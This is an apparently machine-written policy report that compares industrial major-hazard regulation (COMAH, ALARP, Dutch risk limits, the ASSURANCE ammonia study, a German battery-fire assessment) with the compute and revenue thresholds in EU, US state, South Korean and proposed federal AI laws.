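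Published advice from HSE, the British regulator, suggests that battery sites fall outside COMAH. As of November 2026, HSE's *Battery energy storage systems* lists six sets of legal duties for people who design, install or run these sites, including general health and safety law and rules on explosive atmospheres, electricity and construction. COMAH is not among them, and HSE tells operators that complying with the six will manage the health and safety risks. One of the six requires operators with 25 tonnes or more of dangerous substances to notify the local fire service. HSE does not explain why it omits COMAH or say that COMAH could never apply to a battery site.

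A site outside COMAH has no duties under either tier. HSE also expects planning authorities to consult it only about proposals near existing major-hazard sites, pipelines or licensed explosives sites, so it may have no part in a decision to build a battery site elsewhere.

German practice includes a method for estimating the gases, which allows a more direct test of the objectors' argument. Woiwode and Brückner (2025), in *Fachtechnische Stellungnahme zur Störfallrelevanz einer Lithium-Eisenphosphat-Batteriespeicheranlage am Standort Kölsa*, assessed a planned battery site in Brandenburg for a construction company. They concluded that intact cells in normal use do not count as a stock of dangerous substances, because German chemicals law treats a battery as a manufactured article. The Seveso Expert Group similarly allows operators to count the net chemical content of an article only for explosives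 and fireworks. The exclusion of intact cells does not cover the gases from a fire, so Woiwode and Brückner also calculated those.

Manufacturers keep the exact composition of their cells secret, so the consultants used the maximum share for each ingredient. A full container from one supplier weighs 45 tonnes, including up to 29.25 tonnes of batteries. The consultants estimated that these batteries contain about 870 kilograms of fluorine in a plastic and another 660 in a salt. Following guidance from Germany's Commission on Process Safety, an expert advisory body, they assumed that all the fluorine becomes hydrogen fluoride. Since 19 kilograms of fluorine make 20 of hydrogen fluoride, one container could produce about 1.61 tonnes. They also followed the guidance in assuming that a tenth of the carbon becomes carbon monoxide, which is toxic and flammable. This would add 2.57 tonnes of carbon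 monoxide.

The containers stand in pairs, and the consultants assumed that a fire would burn one whole pair. They ruled out a larger fire because of the planned fire walls and the spacing between pairs. The burning pair would produce 3.22 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, which belongs to the most acutely toxic category, where the lower tier begins at 5 tonnes. With the carbon monoxide included, the health sum is 0.75 and the physical sum is 0.51, so the fire would not bring the site under the rules. The other rows of this table use the same quantities per container.

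| Containers that burn | Hydrogen fluoride (tonnes) | Carbon monoxide (tonnes) | Lower-tier health sum | Lower-tier physical sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 2.57 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 2 (the consultants' case) | 3.22 | 5.14 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 4.83 | 7.71 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 10.28 | 1.49 | 1.03 |

A third burning container would put the site in the lower tier, so whether the law applies depends on the fire walls, however many containers the operator installs. At the chlorine store, by contrast, better valves do not change the tonnage. For substances that form in an accident, operators have a good incentive to build better safeguards, because doing so can keep a site from being covered. But they can also avoid coverage by making an optimistic assumption about the safeguards. In this case, the party that wanted the site built paid for the assessment.

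The objectors have a good case on the wording of the law, because a gas that could foreseeably form in a fire fits the definition. That doesn't mean every battery site is covered, since a small site, or one with well-separated containers, could stay below the thresholds. HSE's list would be easier to defend if HSE published a calculation like the German one, or explained why it thinks none is necessary. The science is also unsettled. *Flammable and Toxic Gases from Batteries in Thermal Runaway*, a Lund University review by Heimdal Nilsson, Sahlberg and colleagues, describes the safety challenges of thermal runaway as incompletely understood.

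### How far chemistry limits the danger

Substances that form only when a process goes wrong are the closest parallel in industrial safety law to an AI model whose dangerous abilities appear only after training or release. In both cases, a check of what is present at the start may not reveal the hazard. But the chemical operator has a great advantage, because the ingredients limit what can form. A battery fire cannot produce more hydrogen fluoride than the fluorine in the batteries allows, and a reactor without chlorine cannot produce the dioxin released at Seveso.

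That limit cannot be exceeded, but it is often too high to show whether a site falls under the rules. If all the carbon in one of the German containers became carbon monoxide, it would produce nearly 26 tonnes, more than twice the lower-tier quantity for flammable gases. The consultants' figure is a tenth of that because they assumed that most of the carbon burns completely. If just under a fifth burned incompletely, two containers would be enough to bring the site under the rules. Their result therefore depends on experience of how fires behave as well as on the amount of carbon.

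The choice of which accident to model matters just as much. The consultants assumed that the phosphorus in the cells would have enough oxygen to burn to phosphorus pentoxide, which does not count as acutely toxic under the rules. With too little oxygen, some of the phosphorus could form phosphine, a very poisonous gas, though Woiwode and Brückner expect only small amounts even then. The consultants also modelled a fire, whereas Cox is partly concerned with flammable gases that escape from the cells and ignite later. The same batteries can produce different gases in the two cases.

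Chemists can narrow such uncertainties by heating a few grams of a mixture in a calorimeter, measuring when it starts to release heat, and calculating what would happen in a full-sized vessel. They can also consult records of earlier accidents. Neither method finds every dangerous reaction. At Seveso, the chemists knew about the violent reaction at high temperature but had missed the slow one that led up to it, and there are far too many possible mixtures to test them all. Even so, a missed reaction can only involve the materials in the vessel, so an operator can reduce the worst case by keeping less of them there.

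AI developers have no equivalent of the fluorine calculation. They can count the operations used in training and examine the training data, but no known law lets them calculate a model's maximum ability from either. Nor can they assume that a model lacks a skill because no one set out to teach it. A legislator could still borrow the directive's test and impose duties where it is reasonable to foresee that a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Developers would then have to forecast from earlier models and smaller experiments, much as chemists use accident records and calorimeters. Unlike the chemists, they would have no physical limit on how far wrong the forecast could be.

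## How do regulators decide that an industrial site is safe enough?

The law covers a chemical site because of what it holds or what could form there in an accident. An inspector then has to judge whether the site has enough valves, gas detectors and distance from its neighbours. British inspectors rely mainly on the ALARP test, which requires an operator to keep reducing risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test is backed by a few numerical limits on the risk of death. Dutch law relies more on a numerical limit. In both countries, someone has to estimate how likely an accident is to kill people.

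### The coal mine case

ALARP goes back to the death of a coal miner named Edwards when part of an underground roadway gave way. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. According to CASCAIDr (2017), a British legal advice charity, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that prevention had not been "reasonably practicable".

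In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained how to apply those words. The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant by comparison. The Coal Board had not done this. Only some of its roadways needed shoring up, so the cost of securing all of them was the wrong figure to use.

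Under the ruling, an owner must take a safety measure even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. An owner who doesn't take a measure must prove that it would have been unreasonable. Britain's main safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE applies the gross disproportion test to both that phrase and ALARP.

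### Three regions of risk

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the regulator fits this test into a wider framework, which it first developed for nuclear power stations in 1988. The framework divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

HSE rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Bans are rare, but in 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control. Broadly acceptable risks are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further action on them, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable step to reduce them.

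Most of the argument is about the tolerable region in between. An operator whose risk falls there may carry on only after assessing it properly and reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable, and must review it periodically in case new knowledge or equipment makes further measures worthwhile. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". Society is willing to live with a tolerable risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or other benefits, even though some people would rather not have it imposed on them.

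Whether a site passes therefore depends on what the operator could still do to reduce the risk, not just on its risk figure. A plant that exposes its neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000 can fail if a cheap valve would halve that risk. Another plant, at 1 in 12,000, can pass if every remaining improvement would be ruinously expensive.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first expects operators to follow established good practice, such as official codes and engineering standards, whatever the risk estimates show, so inspectors seldom start from a calculation. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if it runs for only a few minutes. Further risk assessment matters more where good practice doesn't exist or doesn't fit, as with a new technology. If the likelihood of an accident is very uncertain, HSE assumes the accident will happen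 and concentrates on the consequences.

### Limits in Britain and the Netherlands

HSE sets numerical boundaries only for the risk of death. Koessler and colleagues cite its limits for the public when discussing risk thresholds for AI. The table also includes the Dutch limit for new housing.

| Who or what the limit concerns | Yearly frequency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A British worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this |
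| A member of the British public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Either of them | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this |
| An accident at a British site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |
| A place near a Dutch hazard where new homes are planned | 1 in 1,000,000 | Authorities may not exceed this |

HSE describes its boundaries as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and admits that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,400 in construction. The average miner's risk was about a fifteenth of the limit for workers. A few people can face much greater danger than the average, but for most British employers the duty to keep reducing risk is more demanding than the limit.

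The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people covers societal risk, which a limit on individual risk can miss. Suppose a plant has 5,000 neighbours and, once every 4,000 years on average, has an accident that kills 50 of them. Each neighbour's yearly risk of death is 1/4,000 × 50/5,000, or 1 in 400,000, which is well inside the tolerable region. But the accident is still too frequent for HSE's societal limit. Even at that limit, a country with 100 such plants could expect one such accident every 50 years.

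Like the Seveso tonnages, HSE's societal limit is partly based on what negotiators and politicians were prepared to accept. HSE had studied the industrial installations around Canvey Island on the Thames, Parliament debated the results, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE then used the level of risk at Canvey as a guide for other major industrial sites. It warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

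The Dutch limit applies to the risk at a location, which planners can calculate even if nobody lives there. Gemeenteblad (2026), the Dutch municipal gazette, defines this location-based risk as the yearly chance that a person who stays at a spot continuously and unprotected dies as a direct result of an accident with a dangerous substance. Planners can draw a line on a map through all the points where the risk is one in a million and keep new homes outside it.

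The line also binds the authorities, whereas HSE only advises British planners. A decree on transport routes in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2013), distinguishes a limit value from a guide value. An authority that allows new vulnerable buildings must observe the limit of one in a million. For less vulnerable buildings, the same number is a guide value, which the authority need only take into account. HSE generally advises against significant housing where the yearly individual risk is above 10 in a million, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between.

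The Dutch limit is numerically a hundred times stricter than the British limit for the public, but the two serve different purposes. The British limit is the point beyond which even an existing activity is unacceptable. The Dutch limit keeps new homes away from existing hazards, which is relatively cheap to do before anyone builds. On new housing, where the comparison is fairer, the two countries differ by at most a factor of ten.

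The gap is wider for accidents with many deaths. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives the Dutch criterion as a yearly frequency of 10⁻³/N² for accidents that kill N people or more. An accident that kills ten or more people is acceptable once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 50 or more is acceptable once in 2.5 million years, a frequency 500 times lower than HSE's. Squaring N builds in an aversion to disasters, since an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Dutch planners used the formula as a benchmark to justify their decisions against, but it was not binding, unlike the individual limit.

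### What a safety measure is worth

In the tolerable region, an operator who wants to refuse a safety measure may compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from the British pipeline operators' association, puts the test as a formula. The operator may refuse the measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

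where the disproportion factor is the number of times that costs may exceed benefits before the difference counts as gross.

A safety measure that lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10 workers and lasts 20 years prevents an average of 0.0001 × 10 × 20 = 0.02 deaths, or one death for every 50 sites that install it. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator must spend up to £120,000 on the measure. The operator would therefore have to install a £100,000 alarm system, even though it costs two and a half times its calculated benefit, but could refuse one that costs £150,000.

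The £2 million is close to the official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 for the loss of life and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output. With the official figure, the most the operator would have to pay rises to about £136,000.

The disproportion factor has a weaker basis. HSE has no formula for it and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to judge it. Its nuclear inspectors start from the factors suggested in a submission to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for those at high risk. Inspectors of other hazardous installations use similar rules of thumb.

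Technical conventions such as discounting can also change which measures are required. HSE discounts future benefits because people generally prefer to have them sooner, and its effective rate for health and safety is 1.5% a year. The measure for the 10 workers yields benefits of £2,000 a year. Discounting reduces the value of 20 years of these benefits from £40,000 to about £34,000, and the most the operator must pay falls from £120,000 to about £103,000. An alarm system priced at £110,000 would then be optional rather than compulsory.

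Some lawyers and politicians think the test is too strict. According to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, an article by the British law firm Burges Salmon, a Supreme Court judgment called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. A government taskforce led by John Fingleton agreed in its 2025 review of nuclear regulation. It proposed legislation to test whether a measure is proportionate to the level of risk. If that meant a factor of 1, the operator in the example would have to pay only £40,000.

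Nuclear Engineering International reports that the taskforce also wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define tolerable risk for the whole country. The government is acting on all of the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. HSE (2025) is separately reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

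### How an assessment produces a risk figure

At a major chemical site, figures like the example's assumed reduction of 1 in 10,000 come from a quantitative risk assessment. The assessment traces an accident from the first failure to the resulting deaths and multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

Analysts begin by listing scenarios in which a dangerous substance could escape. They might go through the plant pipe by pipe, asking what would happen if the pressure rose or the flow stopped. They may also work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

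Analysts then estimate how often each scenario will happen. For common parts, they can use databases of past failures. If large pipes break about once in 10 million years per metre, a 100-metre pipe should break about once in 100,000 years. For less standard accidents, analysts multiply the frequencies and probabilities of simpler events. Suppose that a site receives 10 ammonia deliveries a year, that 1 driver in 10,000 pulls away with the hose still attached, and that the automatic shut-off valve fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of a large leak is 10 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 per year, or once in 100,000 years. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If a maintenance crew neglects both the hose and the valve, a leak is more likely than calculated.

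Dispersion models estimate how fast the substance escapes, how much of it evaporates and how far the wind carries it. The cloud thins quickly on a breezy afternoon but can spread along the ground for kilometres on a still night, so analysts repeat the calculation for several kinds of weather. They commonly calculate individual risk for a hypothetical person who stays at one point day and night, but for societal risk they need a map of how many people are in each place.

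The last step turns exposure into a chance of death, usually with a formula called a probit function:

Pr = a + b ln(Cⁿt)

C is the concentration of the gas and t is how long a person breathes it. The constants a, b and n differ between substances, and toxicologists estimate them largely from animal experiments. If n is 2, doubling the concentration does as much harm as quadrupling the time. At a Pr of 5, half of the people exposed die. At a Pr of 4 about 16% die, and at a Pr of 3 about 2%.

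Suppose the wind carries the leaking ammonia towards a particular house a tenth of the time, and someone standing there would then have a 30% chance of dying. The leak adds 1/100,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 to the risk at the house, or 3 in 10 million a year. Ten scenarios like this would bring the total to 3 in a million a year. Dutch authorities could not allow new homes there, and HSE would look more closely at a proposal to build them.

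### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The simplest test of how measurable such a figure is would be to give several teams the same plant and compare their answers. The European Union has helped pay for two such exercises. In the first, between 1988 and 1990, teams assessed an ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank. According to CORDIS, the EU's research project database, one participant planned to run its software twice, once quickly with default settings and once with more carefully prepared data.

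The second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. Its seven teams came from organisations experienced in this work, including the Dutch research institute TNO, the consultancy Det Norske Veritas and HSE. They studied a real ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. The store had a refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and lorries. All seven teams had the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions. The coordinators disguised the surroundings and invented a denser population than the real one to make differences between the teams easier to see.

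Each team first listed the hazards and then assessed the risk with its own methods. Lauridsen and colleagues, who coordinated the project, also gave the teams a set of common accidents. Six teams gave numerical estimates of how often these would happen, and the estimates differed by factors of up to about 25,000. The coordinators then traced the causes of the differences, fixed some of the assumptions and had the teams recalculate.

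| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | After common assumptions, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch distribution pipe | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 |
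| Failure of the arm that unloads lorries | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a lorry's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes was over simple facts. One team counted 10 metres of the 10-inch pipe, while others counted about 900. One assumed the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, while another assumed 20. The teams would have settled such questions with closer contact with the plant's staff, so the first estimates make the method look worse than it is.

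Other differences came from judgement. Some teams consulted the same database but took different numbers from it. For the unloading arm, one team considered a mechanical break, a lorry driving off too early and two kinds of faulty connection. It found data only for the break, and its guesses for the rest accounted for most of its estimate. That estimate was an outlier, but not obviously the least accurate, because the team had considered more ways for the arm to fail than some of the others had. The other teams' estimates for the arm differ by a factor of 40.

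The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. For a ruptured ship's tank, their estimates of the distance at which about 1% of people would die ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Scientists did not know how cold liquid ammonia behaves when it pours onto water, and the teams assumed that anywhere from 8% to 60% would evaporate. For the big refrigerated tank, they disagreed partly because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole tank vanished at once, others that the inner wall broke while the outer concrete wall held, and one that 40% of the roof gave way.

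The overall risk estimates varied less than the most variable of their inputs, but still enough to matter to a planner. Five teams produced comparable maps of individual risk. The line marking a risk of one in 100,000 a year had an average radius of 125 metres on one team's map and 1,310 metres on another's. For one in a million, the Dutch limit for new homes, the radius ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. The Dutch rule would therefore keep new homes off about 2 square kilometres of land according to one team and nearly 9 according to another.

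Societal risk was harder to estimate consistently. For an accident with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. The Dutch benchmark for that frequency is 10 deaths, so every team that did the calculation found that the plant exceeded it. That agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the coordinators had deliberately set the population near the plant unrealistically high. With a realistic population, some teams might have passed the plant and others failed it.

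Analysts would still disagree if regulators dropped the probabilities. French planners at the time looked mainly at how far the harm from an accident could reach, whatever its likelihood. For a burst pressurised tank in unfavourable weather, the teams' estimates of how far the lethal zone would extend ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the choice of analyst can affect a planning decision more than the choice between the French and Dutch approaches.

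The teams did agree on priorities, and all identified the most important accidents. The six that calculated frequencies all ranked the rupture of a lorry's tank as the least likely of the common accidents, and nearly all put the same few at the top. The seventh team counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail, without considering how reliable each one was, and rated the tank rupture among the most likely accidents.

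### Steering the figures

If seven competent teams with no stake in the result can differ this much, an operator that wants a particular result can often find favorable assumptions, which need not be dishonest. An analyst can use the lower of two published failure rates, leave out a cause for which there are no data, or assume that staff close a valve within one minute instead of ten. The assumption that fire walls would hold at the German battery site was a choice of this kind.

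In the ALARP decision about the 10 workers, a tenfold lower estimate of the risk reduction would cut the most the operator must pay from £120,000 to £12,000, and a tenfold higher one would raise it to £1.2 million. For many accidents in the ASSURANCE project, the uncertainty about frequency was far greater than the threefold difference between the disproportion factors of 1 and 3 that lawyers argue over.

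Operators can also make the figures look better by rearranging the work. If a job carries a yearly risk of death of 1 in 500 for anyone who does it full time, splitting it among four workers for three months each reduces each worker's risk to 1 in 2,000. That is within the limit, but the expected number of deaths stays the same. HSE guards against this by assessing a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, however often the employer replaces the real workers. It also applies its societal limit to everything one company controls at a location, so an operator cannot meet the limit by dividing a site into smaller parts.

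HSE also has rules for cost comparisons. Operators should test how much the result changes when they vary the assumptions, particularly if they are using the comparison to argue that a measure is unnecessary. They may not rest an ALARP case on cost-benefit analysis alone, or use it to justify falling short of existing good practice. These rules make it harder to steer the result, but an inspector still needs the time and expertise to find the assumption that matters.

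Defenders of quantitative assessment reply that its main value lies in comparing options and exposing the reasoning to others. Suppose one team calculates the risk from an unloading hose with and without an extra shut-off valve. If its failure rate for hoses is ten times too high, both results are too, but the conclusion that the valve removes 90% of the risk still stands. The ASSURANCE teams' agreement on priorities supports this argument. But it helps less with deciding whether a site is safe enough, because an error that cancels out in a comparison of two options remains when a regulator compares the total risk with one in a million, or when an operator decides that the next valve is too expensive.

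The case for scrutiny is stronger, because the ASSURANCE teams had to write down their pipe lengths and failure rates. This let the coordinators find out why the teams disagreed and, for the 10-inch pipe, reduce a 20,000-fold difference to a sixfold one. They could not have done so if the seven teams had only given unexplained opinions that the plant was safe. Laurent, Pey and colleagues (2021), in *A critical perspective on the implementation of the EU Council Seveso Directives*, see a benefit in making companies examine their own plants critically. They also think that even quantitative risk assessment is fallible, and want Europe to standardise the criteria.

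In the Netherlands, a minister sets the rules for calculating location-based risk. A binding limit needs rules like these, because otherwise a developer could choose the consultant who calculated the smallest risk zone. With a prescribed method, two consultants should draw nearly the same boundary, and a neighbour can check whether they followed the rules. The drawback is that any mistake in the method affects every calculation. If the official failure rate for a type of tank is too low, every home near such a tank is at greater risk than the map shows, and comparing the consultants' results would not reveal the error.

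HSE relies less on the risk figure as the number of people an accident could harm increases. Where that number is large, HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* tells inspectors to give more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about probability. An operator who wants to leave out a standard shut-off valve at such a site is unlikely to persuade inspectors by citing a lower failure rate for the hose.

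## Which quantities bring an AI developer or model under the law?

AI laws use numbers mostly to determine who has duties, and they have nothing like HSE's limits on the yearly risk of death. In December 2026 the main measure is still training compute, and most American laws and bills add a company's revenue or spending.

### The European presumption

Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act imposes the heaviest duties on those "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers can't test for these capabilities before training, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute.

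The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as *Edwards v National Coal Board* put it on the mine owner. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Under Article 52, the developer may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A developer that had spent 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on an inefficient model, well behind the leaders, might argue this. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as having systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

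The act's recitals count all compute used to improve a model's abilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. That answers one of the questions about counting that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with two ways to estimate the total. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Or it can start from the model. For the most common design, compute is roughly

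6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it to 1.02 × 10²⁵.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the legal provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

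A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, indicates whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose and so needs basic documentation. The two figures resemble Seveso's two tiers, but the upper figure is a hundred times the lower, whereas the ratio for Seveso substances is usually between two and ten.

### Three American states and South Korea

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Later fine-tuning and other modifications count towards the total, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Because the threshold is part of a definition and not a presumption, a developer whose model exceeds it cannot avoid the law by arguing that the model is harmless.

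A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model intending to use 10²⁶ operations, which resembles Seveso's rule on "anticipated" substances. The committee's wording refers to compute that the company itself has used or intends to use, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model appears to fall outside the law.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

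The heavier duties apply only to a "large" developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, but it chooses those thresholds itself. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including risks from models that only its own staff use.

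The revenue threshold was $100 million until legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's legislature first wrote the RAISE Act to cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this with the same $500 million revenue test California uses. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, find that the two laws overwhelmingly converge, with minor but meaningful differences. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

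The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Illinois differs by requiring leading developers to have independent auditors check every year that they are following their own frameworks. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

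South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the training-compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of systems above that threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

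The bill uses 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier developers, then adds two tiers based on revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's revenue threshold, the spending test mostly determines which developers count as "large".

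The bill summarised in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office would require large developers to have a safety framework and a yearly audit. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an acceptance criterion, which the state laws lack, though the bill attaches no number to it. The bill would override the state laws on the same subjects.

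HB9925 went to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action by September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold. The policy framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which sets the same compute threshold.

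David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also argued on 30 November that leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

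He has a point about compute alone. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run would now cost around $3.5 million, based on the costs and price trend that Heim and Koessler reported, and many startups could raise that much.

But Anthropic's June framework also has the financial test. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A bill with both tests would not cover a startup with $20 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget, however large its model. Sacks's objection would then mainly concern startups that had grown to $500 million in AI revenue, and it is harder to argue that companies of that size can't afford an evaluation.

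Safety advocates criticized the draft for different reasons. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would need a court order to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on overriding state laws.

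| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Quantity | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notify, evaluate and reduce risks |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations | Model reports and incident reports |
| California SB 53, large developers | In force | The same, plus revenue above $500 million a year | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
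| New York RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | As in California | Close to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Begins January 2027; audits from 2028 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's, plus yearly audits for leading developers |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | 10²⁶ FLOP | Assess and reduce risks |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | More than 10²⁶ operations, $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending over three years | Safety framework and yearly audit |
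| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | The same compute, $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Tests, risk reports and outside evaluation |

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

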